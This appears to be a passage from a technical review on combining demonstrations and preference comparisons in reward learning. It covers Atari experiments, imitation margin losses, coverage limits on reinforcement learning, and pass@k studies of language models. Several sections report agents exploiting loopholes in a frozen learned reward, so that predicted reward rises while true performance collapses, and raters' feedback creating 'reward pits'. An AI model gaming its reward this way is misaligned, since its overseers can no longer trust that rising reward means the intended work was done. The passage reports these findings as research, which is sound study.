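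Brown and colleagues used simulation because it made many repetitions practical, and it also lets researchers measure success against a known reward. Those are good reasons, and the results make a reasonable case that joint learning gets more from limited data when demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same goal. But the simulated demonstrators were skilled agents pursuing that goal, and the Anthropic-HH demonstrations were replies that raters had already chosen. The experiments therefore tested joint learning under the conditions that favor it most, without the conflict between sources that makes the design choice difficult.

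## What the Atari experiments show about conflicting demonstrations

An older set of experiments does include conflicts between demonstrations and comparisons. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. An expert game tester recorded the demonstrations, and he played far better than the agents in some games and far worse in others. The agents were small networks with little resemblance to current language models. But the researchers ran them with and without demonstrations, and in one trial they also weakened the demonstrations' influence partway through training. The experiments are therefore an unusually direct test of what demonstrations do when they conflict with comparisons.

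### From recorded games to a learned reward

The policy is a deep Q-network. For each action the agent could take on the current screen, the network estimates a value $Q$, the total future reward to expect after that action. The agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. Training proceeds in five steps:

1. The agent trains on the recorded games and learns to copy the expert.
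2. The agent plays, and a rater compares 500 pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts about 1.7 seconds. The rater can prefer one clip, call them equal, or reject the pair as impossible to compare.
3. The researchers fit a reward model to these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the total reward over each clip.
4. The agent trains on the recorded games again. Part of its loss needs a reward for every recorded step, and before step 3 the reward model could supply only small random numbers.
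5. The agent plays 50 million steps in 500 rounds. The rater keeps comparing new clips, and the researchers update the reward model after each round.

The full schedule uses 6,800 labels, and shorter schedules use 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rater can give 750 labels an hour, so the full schedule takes about nine hours. Even with the full schedule, the rater sees less than 1% of what the agent does.

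In most runs, the rater was a program that picked whichever clip earned more points. This made it practical to do many runs and let the researchers check the learned reward against the true one. The agent never had access to the score. In a few runs, human contractors rated the clips instead.

### A loss that keeps the expert's actions on top

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, designed the algorithm that trains the policy. Its imitation term is a margin loss. For a recorded screen $s$ on which the expert took action $a_E$, the loss is

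$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\,\big] - Q(s,a_E),$$

where $\ell(a_E,a)$ is zero for the expert's own action and a fixed positive margin for every other action. The loss is zero only if the expert's action leads all the others by at least that margin.

Suppose the expert braked on some screen in a racing game, but the learned reward implies a value of 2 for braking and 2.5 for accelerating. With a margin of 1 added to the value of accelerating, the loss is $3.5 - 2 = 1.5$. Reducing this loss raises the value of braking and lowers the value of accelerating, even though the reward favors accelerating. A second loss pulls both values back toward what the reward implies, so the values settle on a compromise between the two losses.

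Ibarz and colleagues set the margin to 1 and scaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05. The margin is 20 times the typical variation in reward from one step to the next. Values add up rewards over many steps, so a large long-term advantage could still outweigh the margin, but a small improvement on the expert's action would be unlikely to.

The margin loss stays on throughout training. The recorded games also stay in the agent's memory permanently, and a priority bonus makes the agent train on them more often. So although comparisons alone can define the reward, demonstrations do much more than start the policy. Like the KL penalty, the margin loss keeps pulling the agent toward the demonstrators' behavior. It applies directly only to screens in the recordings, but it also affects other screens because the network tends to treat similar screens alike.

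### Nine games with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues compared imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both together with automatic labels. They made the automatic labels by pairing each clip from the agent's first games with a random clip from the expert's and marking the expert's as better. Under the full schedule, this added 1,000 labels to the rater's 6,800. The setup with automatic labels is a form of joint reward learning, because the demonstrations inform the reward as well as the policy. In LEOPARD, Brown and colleagues extend this by also ranking demonstrations above the agent's later behavior.

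The table puts the published scores beside those of Hester and colleagues, who used the same recordings but trained on the true game score.

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | True score only | True score and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,400 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 275 | 308 |
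| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 2,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not stated | 35,000 | 22,300 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 0 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 154 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 20,700 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,860 | 12,400 |

The comparison columns show results with 6,800 labels. The two projects measured their scores differently, so small gaps between the left and right halves mean little.

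Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent without them made no progress. Points are rare in these games, so nearly every pair of early clips shows two agents earning nothing, and the rater can only call them equal. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the shortest label schedule beat one with the longest schedule and no demonstrations.

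A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved scores significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set. This fits the argument that demonstrations mainly help by bringing the agent to states where comparisons are informative.

Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations and comparisons together beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, which would make eight games, but they give the number as seven in their abstract. In the discussion, they link the figure of seven to about 1,000 comparisons, so the two counts may refer to different amounts of feedback, though they don't explain the difference.

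### Three games with a weak expert

In Enduro, Breakout and Pong, the expert scored below an agent that learned from comparisons alone. These games most resemble the two-reply example, because the demonstrated behavior is not what the rater prefers.

Enduro is a racing game that awards points for speed. The expert averaged 641 and never scored more than 803. Agents reached about 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. Both results are well above the expert's best, so the margin loss did not hold the agent to the expert's level. However, demonstrations seem to have lowered its score by about a quarter.

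These two figures cannot show whether the harm came through the policy or through the automatic labels. Other evidence points to the policy. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations hurt Enduro even without automatic labels, and that the learned reward tracked the true score well there, especially over longer stretches of play. Hester and colleagues also got a lower score with demonstrations than without them, 1,930 against 2,200, and the demonstrations could not have distorted a reward that was the game score itself. (Their agent without demonstrations also lacked some regularization, so this comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

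More comparisons did not solve the problem of conflicting demonstrations. In Enduro, extra labels raised the score only in runs without demonstrations. More comparisons also don't remove the demonstrators' influence when training uses a KL penalty.

Whether a weak expert's demonstrations do harm also depends on what the agent could have learned without them. Ibarz and colleagues extended a 2017 method by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm. The 2017 agent scored 0 in Enduro with 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations, so even a mediocre player's demonstrations might have helped it.

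Training on Breakout went wrong for a different reason. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and the best strategy is to open a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The expert's games didn't include it. Ibarz and colleagues report that automatic labels hurt performance here and blame the quality of the demonstrations. Demonstrations did no visible harm in Breakout when the true score was the reward, so the damage probably came through the learned reward, as critics of joint reward learning would predict.

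The automatic labels in Breakout may have been correct, since they only ranked the expert above the agent's first attempts, which were probably worse. But a reward model has to generalize, and it could have learned that good screens look like the expert's, which would not lead it to favor a tunnel. The evidence is noisy, though, because Breakout scores depend heavily on whether the agent happens to discover tunneling in a particular run.

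An agent can also learn a reward from weak demonstrations and then outperform them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which fits a reward to demonstrations ranked from worst to best. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221 using 12 ranked games from partly trained agents, the best of which scored 32. Ranking poor demonstrations still shows which ones are better, information that is lost when all of them are simply labeled as better than the agent's play.

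T-REX doesn't use demonstrations to start the policy, which lowers its scores in games that need exploration. It scored 0 in Hero. It also scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge when trained on ranked games from human novices, the best of whom had scored 2,600. The T-REX paper compares its results with the scores published by Ibarz and colleagues but did not rerun their method. It also says their agent used 3,400 labels, whereas Ibarz and colleagues list those scores under the full schedule of 6,800.

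Pong shows that demonstrations from a weak expert don't always harm the agent. The expert lost by eight points on average, yet agents won by 19 points out of a possible 21 with or without demonstrations. When trained on the true score, however, Hester and colleagues' agent did worse with demonstrations, winning by 11 points rather than 17. Enduro remains the clearest case of demonstrations doing harm through the policy, but it is only one of the three games with a weak expert.

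### Good demonstrations and comparisons that miss the point

In Private Eye, imitation alone is hard to beat. Hester and colleagues' agent scored about 43,000 by imitation and 42,500 when it learned from both demonstrations and the true score. Ibarz and colleagues found that adding comparisons to the demonstrations was "seriously damaging" unless automatic labels also taught the reward model to prefer the expert's play. With those labels, their agent reached 52,000.

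The expert played for points and the simulated rater favored clips with more points, so their aims didn't conflict. The problem was more likely a lack of information. Most pairs of clips in Private Eye contain no points, so the comparisons leave the reward for most situations undetermined. The agent still tries to maximize the predicted reward in those situations, which can lead it away from a good imitation. Automatic labels supply some of the missing information. They also raised scores in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, which is the best evidence for joint learning in these experiments.

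Joint learning did less well in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. The expert averaged more than 74,000 points. Agents trained on the learned reward never learned to surface, and the one given demonstrations and automatic labels scored about 500. An agent trained on the true score with the same demonstrations reached 12,400.

Two features of the setup explain this. The researchers removed the boundaries between games, so running out of air brought only a small penalty, which the agent could make up for by shooting more enemies. Comparisons also convey poorly how large a difference in reward is. A rater gives the same label to 10 points against 11 as to 10 against 100, so the labels did not show how many more points the agent could score by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface. The expert must have surfaced regularly to score so highly, but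 the agent did not learn this from either the margin loss or the automatic labels.

### Human raters and a different idea of good play

With the simulated rater, demonstrations conflict with comparisons mainly when the expert plays badly. The expert plays for the same score that the rater uses to make comparisons, so these conflicts come from a lack of skill rather than from different values. These runs don't test the case of a person who drives one way but wants to be driven another.

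The runs with human raters come closer to a conflict over values. Ibarz and colleagues told contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning to judge only what they could see in each clip. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized clips in which the character died. The game score doesn't penalize death, so the learned reward diverged from it, and the agent became passive. This happened even though the expert's recordings averaged 33,220 points and the margin loss was active throughout.

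In Pong and Breakout, the contractors favored clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored. With the resulting reward, the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. Ibarz and colleagues attribute such results to raters trying to encourage useful steps toward the goal. They found that this feedback created "reward pits", where the agent repeats the same fruitless behavior.

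These raters probably did not want an agent that explores passively or misses the ball. Their view of good play was reasonable for clips of less than two seconds, but training on the resulting reward produced a bad policy. The demonstrations were a better guide to the whole task in Montezuma's Revenge, though the expert played Pong poorly. Random error also contributed, since the contractors mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Simulated errors at that rate seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most other games.

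Human feedback did worse than the simulated rater in some games, about as well in most, and better in Beamrider, probably because the contractors rewarded useful intermediate steps. But the evidence on human raters is thin, because each setup with human feedback was run only once, compared with three times for each simulated setup.

### Fading out the imitation loss

Ibarz and colleagues recognized that the margin loss could hold an agent back where the expert was weak. In a trial described in an appendix, they gradually phased out the loss during training. The score improved in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye as the loss faded.

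They list this among their unsuccessful ideas, because it did not improve results overall. For the question of conflicting demonstrations, it is the most informative trial in the paper. Runs with and without demonstrations differ in the starting policy, the contents of the agent's memory and the clips that raters see. The phase-out trial keeps the demonstrated start and weakens only the later pull toward the expert. (The clips can still change as a result, because a different policy produces different clips.)

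The improvement in Enduro supports the view that a conflict can persist in the policy. The reward favored faster driving all along, and the agent came closer to that behavior once the imitation loss weakened. But the result is also encouraging for the role split, because it suggests that the lasting loss did more harm than the starting policy and that a designer can reduce the loss without changing the reward. If the demonstrations had been part of the reward, they would have kept influencing it even after the imitation loss was phased out.

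The results in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye are harder to fit with a simple version of the role split, because the comparisons could not take over from the demonstrations. Without the margin loss, the agent lost some of what it had learned from the expert, even though it had already reached parts of the game it would never have found alone.

Supporters of joint learning can argue that the agent left the expert's route after the imitation loss was gone because the reward did not capture enough of the expert's reasons for acting. Automatic labels succeeded in both games, which fits this explanation.

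However, an agent may need continued imitation even when its reward is correct. Hester and colleagues used the true score as the reward, and in the hardest games their agent trained on the demonstrations more and more often as it reached new screens. They also tested earlier methods that put demonstrations in the agent's memory without an imitation loss, and these did much worse on Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. When points are rare, a Q-network gets little feedback to learn from between successes. The drop in the phase-out trial could therefore reflect a weakness of the learning algorithm rather than a gap in the reward.

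An experiment could distinguish these explanations by fading the margin loss in Private Eye both with and without automatic labels. If the score held up only with the labels, the reward would have replaced that loss. If the score fell either way, the agent would need the demonstrations for something this reward doesn't provide. The appendix doesn't include the scores, the fading schedule, the number of runs or whether the trial used automatic labels, so the trial shows the direction of the effects but not their size or reliability.

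Fading is right for Enduro but wrong for Montezuma's Revenge, and a designer can tell which case applies only by knowing the score or how good the expert is. Each Atari game has its own agent, so a designer can choose separately for each game. A language model answers every kind of question with one network, so a single fading schedule would have the same drawback as a single $\beta$ for every prompt.

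The method in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) might avoid this, because it copies the expert's action only where the agent currently estimates that this action has a higher value than its own. In principle, this would drop the bad driving in Enduro and keep the good route in Montezuma's Revenge. *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations* (2022) argues that the estimated values are often unreliable and change frequently, so they are a poor basis for judging the expert. This objection is most serious in games where points are rare, because there the estimates have the least evidence behind them and the agent most needs the expert.

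In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) attribute the problem to using two separate losses, which they consider hard to optimize together and sensitive to noisy demonstrations. They use one objective both to learn from the demonstrations and to improve on them, and report that their agents surpassed the demonstrator in driving games. However, their agents received rewards from the environment, so the method still needs to be tested with a reward learned from comparisons.

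### Reusing the reward without the original policy

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a learned reward can train other policies, which defenders of the role split count as an advantage of keeping the reward separate. They took the reward model from their best run of each game, froze it, and used it to train an agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward climbed while its game score collapsed.

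During normal training, raters can mark down such behavior as soon as it becomes common, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation when raters kept adding labels. But this means the reward was reliable mainly for behavior close to that of the agent trained alongside it. Because the demonstrations had shaped that agent's behavior, they influenced where the reward was accurate, even without automatic labels.

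McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this failure directly in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using simulated comparisons and no demonstrations. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they gave the original agent between 1 million and 8 million steps of training while it learned its reward, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. They repeated each setting ten times and trained five new agents on each frozen reward. With more training, the original agents performed better, but new agents trained on their rewards performed worse.

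McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-trained agent mostly supplies clips of good behavior, so the reward model learns little about how to guide a beginner. Pretraining on demonstrations could have the same effect, because it also removes many bad attempts from the comparisons. These experiments did not test that, and the effect of extra training did not appear in their small tabular tasks. In one of those tasks, averaging five reward models eliminated the failures. Still, McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward cannot train a new agent has learned a policy and not really a reward. By that standard, the comparisons in three of the nine Atari games defined a reward only for an agent that followed a similar path.

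Ibarz and colleagues also tried copying weights from the policy to the reward model and sharing weights between the two, but both destabilized training. InstructGPT's reward model started from an SFT model without this problem. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also started its reward model from an imitation-trained agent, kept an imitation loss on it while fitting it to human judgments, and found that this loss helped. That work used a different kind of network and about 5.1 million marks from raters, compared with a few thousand labels per Atari game. The failure in Atari is therefore weak evidence about whether the practice works in general.

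### Later tests of a lasting imitation loss

Later work tests parts of these findings but doesn't repeat the phase-out trial. The DeepMind agents also kept an imitation loss during reinforcement learning, and people judged 89% of their interactions successful. But the main comparison was with agents trained by imitation alone, so it doesn't show whether the agents still needed that loss.

Robotics provides some evidence that they might. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, a simulated robot arm that had demonstrations in its memory but no imitation loss never stacked four blocks in either of its two runs. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) found that an existing robot-learning method did better when an imitation loss was added. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) trains robots on pairs of preferred and rejected actions and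 also keeps an imitation loss on the original demonstrations. The lasting imitation loss that Ibarz and colleagues used is still a normal part of robot training.

Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) isolate the effect of the starting policy in *KlaskTron-IL*. They trained agents to play a simulated version of Klask, a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The agents started either with random policies or as behavioral clones, and learned from a programmed reward that was either sparse (points for goals only) or dense (with extra rewards for progress), with five agents in each of the four conditions.

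With the sparse reward, cloning reduced the share of games that ended with the agent's peg in its own goal from 34% to 13%. The benefit was uneven, because two of the five random starts collapsed and three did not, and only the increase in game length was statistically clear. With the dense reward, the starting policy made no detectable difference. These results match the Atari pattern in which demonstrations matter most when points are rare. They also fit the idea that the harm in Enduro came from the lasting loss, because a demonstrated start alone had no visible effect when the reward was informative.

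In a single run against one fixed opponent, Sohm and colleagues initially saw signs that cloning made agents worse under the dense reward. Those signs disappeared when they added runs and changed the opponent. The evidence of harm in Enduro is stronger because it comes from three runs per setup, and the gap is similar under the true score. The number of runs behind the phase-out result was not reported, so that result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

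## Whether reinforcement learning can move away from a demonstrated start

Without a KL penalty or a lasting imitation loss, nothing in the training objective favors the demonstrated behavior. In the two-reply example, the best policy then always writes the full reply, no matter how rarely the SFT model wrote it. But reinforcement learning only uses replies that the policy writes during training, and a policy that starts from demonstrations may write the better reply so rarely that training never reinforces it.

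### How often the policy tries the better reply

If a policy writes a certain reply with probability $p$, the chance that this reply appears at least once in $K$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe how much a policy can learn at the start of reinforcement learning. With $p = 0.1$, as in the two-reply example, eight samples include the full reply 57% of the time. If the SFT model wrote it once in a million replies, 10,000 samples would have about a 1% chance of including it, and a 50% chance would take about 700,000 samples. The reward model doesn't score the reply until the policy samples it, so until then even a high score would have no effect on training.

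Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes the problem easy to see. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of replies, and reply $i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. In a group with one full reply (reward 2) and seven brief ones (reward 0), the full reply gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each brief one about −0.4. A single lucky sample therefore gives a strong push in the right direction.

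If all eight replies are brief, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group and point out that it happens mostly on the hardest problems, where the model most needs new behavior. If the starting probability of a full reply is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 would contain one.

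Other algorithms face the same difficulty. With two possible replies, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of the full reply is $p(1-p)$ times the reward gap. For a gap of 2, the slope is 0.5 when the policy writes both replies equally often, 0.18 when it writes the full reply 10% of the time, as the SFT model does, and 0.000002 when it writes it one time in a million. The slope is always positive, so a learner that computed it exactly would eventually favor the full reply, but in the one-in-a-million case an estimate from a few thousand samples is almost always zero.

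The starting policy therefore has very different effects depending on whether its probability of giving the full reply is 10% or one in a million. At 10%, the full reply soon appears and training raises its probability, so it appears more often in the next round. The demonstrators' habit slows training somewhat and then disappears.

### Coverage and the cost of search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn the sampling limit into a theorem. They measure coverage with the coefficient

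$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the KL penalty. This is roughly how many responses a learner must draw from the starting policy before it sees a high reward by chance. A large value means poor coverage.

Foster and colleagues count two costs separately: the responses that the learner draws from the model, and the responses for which it asks for a reward. They prove that the number of draws must be at least of the order of

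$$\min\{\,C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\,\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward. The only way around this is to collect rewards for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, which is hopeless for text. The proof imagines a single hidden response with a high reward. The learner can adjust the model's parameters at random until they happen to favor that response, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of parameters. Otherwise it has to keep drawing from the starting policy until the response turns up.

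The formula shows that relaxing the penalty can greatly increase $C_{\text{cov}}$. The full reply has a starting probability of one in a million and a reward gap of 2. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes it only 7.4 times in a million, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 7.4 and training has little need to find it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes it 99.8% of the time, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about a million. The weaker penalty makes the full reply the goal of training without helping the policy find it.

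Poor coverage raises the number of samples needed, but not necessarily the number of human judgments. Foster and colleagues design an algorithm that draws many responses from the starting model and collects rewards mainly for those that differ enough from earlier ones. The number of rewards it needs does not grow with $C_{\text{cov}}$, although the computation does. They say the algorithm extends readily to comparisons. This matters when comparisons define the reward, because raters' time is usually scarcer than computing power.

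The theorem describes a worst case for a simple class of models, in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed list of features. It also assumes that there are no clues to where the hidden response is. Real tasks often have intermediate steps. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 25% of the time, the probability of getting them all right is about one in a million. But a learner that gets useful feedback after each step needs only a few attempts per step. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind. Under a further assumption about the best policy, a learner that explores token by token needs the model to cover only each token, which is a much milder requirement than covering whole responses.

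### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens old ones

Researchers disagree about how far language models get past this limit in practice. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. A program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The paper measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only makes solutions the model could already produce more likely, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at a large $k$ stays the same.

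One experiment used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems, with eight answers sampled per problem and no KL penalty.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
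| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model far better at solving problems on the first attempt, but slightly reduced the number it could solve given enough attempts. The same pattern held across several model families. Given enough attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, one model solved 23 before training and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23. On a sample of programming problems, the counts were 23 before training and 20 after, and only one of those 20 was newly solved.

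A model given hundreds of attempts might reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning in answers to the hardest problems solved. In one set, the untrained model gave at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. Luck is less of a concern with programming problems, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

They conclude that the original model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and that training mainly makes the model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. Removing the KL penalty did not lift this limit, while including a small one gave a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128. Drawing 32 answers per problem instead of eight improved pass@k slightly, as the sampling formula would predict, but the original model still scored higher at large $k$.

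When demonstrations and comparisons conflict, the sharpening finding is a problem only for behavior that the starting policy almost never produces. A behavior counts as already present if it appears once in 256 attempts. The full reply, at 10%, is well above that threshold, and raising it to nearly 100% is the change that the role split requires.

Work on longer training disputes the conclusion itself. ProRL reports that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and Cai and colleagues cite evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can do this. Yue and colleagues' run of 450 steps cannot rule that out, and they leave open whether scaling up would eventually overtake the original model. But pass@256 kept falling as their run went on, so more steps are not enough by themselves, and training must also preserve the variety of the policy's attempts.

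Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability, and a controlled experiment helps to separate the possibilities. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic with 11 relabeled numbers, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could not rely on what it already knew. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result instead and asked for the starting number. A solver can work forward through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backward from the result, which suits the second.

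Three versions of the model were each fine-tuned on 2,048 worked solutions, which were all forward, all backward, or a random mixture of the two. All three then got about 80% of short problems right. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, accuracy leveled off at about 60% for the forward-only model and 50% for the backward-only model, but reached at least 95% for the model that had seen both strategies. Neither single-strategy model learned the other strategy.

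The mixed model is the closest of these to the two-reply example. Its demonstrations used each strategy half the time, regardless of the problem, and the SFT model did the same. During reinforcement learning, the model kept the same strategies but learned to choose between them based on the problem. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, it reasoned forward about 90% of the time.

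Reinforcement learning also made the model better at carrying out a strategy it already knew, provided that the training problems were harder than those in the demonstrations. This helps reconcile the two sides of the dispute, because a model that makes fewer errors per step can solve long problems it practically never solved before without discovering a new method. However, the experiment used a small model, at most 1,000 training steps and a KL penalty of 0.05, so it doesn't rule out that a larger model trained for longer could find a new strategy.

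Cai and colleagues instead added a few demonstrations where the model was stuck. They sampled each problem up to 256 times and picked ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that were just beyond its ability. A stronger model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the weaker model on them before applying reinforcement learning. They ran three such rounds on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Compared with the original models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points.

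A few dozen well-placed demonstrations can therefore achieve something that ordinary training does not. The method also selects the problems for reinforcement learning by difficulty, so the comparison with ordinary training doesn't show how much of the gain came from the demonstrations. Together, the results support Yue and colleagues' view of what standard training runs do, but they are weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning could do with better exploration.

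### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. For R1, it first fine-tuned the model on a modest number of long worked solutions. R1-Zero learned to reason at length without demonstrations, so they are not always necessary for finding rewarded behavior. But its answers were often hard to read and mixed languages, and the demonstrations used for R1 helped correct these problems.

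R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on vast amounts of human writing, including solved problems. Yue and colleagues argue that without such a start, a language model could not find any reward among the enormous number of possible texts. They also note that open projects in programming and visual reasoning usually begin from instruction-tuned models, because training from a raw pretrained model is unstable and less effective there. R1 went through several stages of training, so comparing it with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of R1's first demonstrations.

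A tighter comparison uses two versions of the same pretrained model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. Yue and colleagues evaluated one that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning alone and another that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's worked solutions. The fine-tuned version solved clearly more problems than the original model at every number of attempts. The version trained with reinforcement learning had a large lead over the original when each model got few attempts, but eventually lost it as the number of attempts grew.

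Those demonstrations came from a far stronger model, however. They show that imitation can give a policy behavior that reinforcement learning would not have found, but demonstrations from people with ordinary skill may not have the same effect. A designer who worries about conflict usually has demonstrations from such people.

### Staying close without a penalty

Even when the policy finds better behavior, reinforcement learning tends not to move it further than necessary. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They also trained models with SFT on the same prompts, and tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The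 reinforcement learning models kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated tests, while the SFT models lost a good deal of theirs.

The KL divergence between the trained and the original model, measured on the new task, predicted most of this loss. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it changed the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this smaller change to the policy learning from its own samples, which shifts probability among outputs it already produces. An algorithm that learned only from the policy's successes, without pushing down its failures, also stayed close to the original model.

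A short calculation shows what staying close does to a demonstrator's habit. Let $S$ be the set of replies that earn the reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, and $\pi_S$ the starting policy restricted to $S$ and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. For any policy $\pi$ that writes only replies in $S$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_S) - \log \pi_0(S).$$

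The second term is the same for all such policies, so the closest one is $\pi_S$. It gives zero probability to replies that don't earn the reward and keeps the starting policy's relative probabilities for the rest. If only full replies earn the reward, $\pi_S$ always writes one, while the SFT model did so only 10% of the time. The distance between them is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ nats. It would be 13.8 nats if the SFT model wrote a full reply one time in a million.

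Reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions near the starting policy therefore does not preserve a habit that lowers the reward, as long as the policy samples the alternative. A KL penalty, by contrast, leaves the lower-reward reply some probability even at the optimum. The argument holds exactly only for a reward with two values, where many replies tie for the best, whereas a reward model gives almost every reply a different score.

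Shenfeld and colleagues also show that the difference in forgetting doesn't come from the algorithm itself. In a small task where a network labeled digits as odd or even, they used SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original behavior, and the network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Demonstrations damage existing abilities most when they differ unnecessarily from what the model already does. SFT on written answers often has this problem, because a demonstrator's wording is only one of many acceptable ones.

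### When SFT runs too long

Extra SFT can make a model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, used a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In the demonstrations, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. The researchers then tested the models with those cards counting as 11, 12 and 13.

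Accuracy under the demonstrated rule rose throughout SFT, but accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then fell. For an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 15.4%. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell from 19.7% to 17.1%, and reinforcement learning returned it to 19.7%. Jin and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly restores what SFT has damaged, and they report that it cannot do so once the model has severely overfitted during SFT.

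These figures only partly support that claim. Qwen recovered completely, while Llama regained about three quarters of its loss. (The paper, an early draft, reports 85% for Llama, which doesn't match its own figures.) Accuracy stayed below 20% throughout, so the differences are only a few percentage points. The result justifies caution about long SFT, but it is weak evidence that the damage is permanent.

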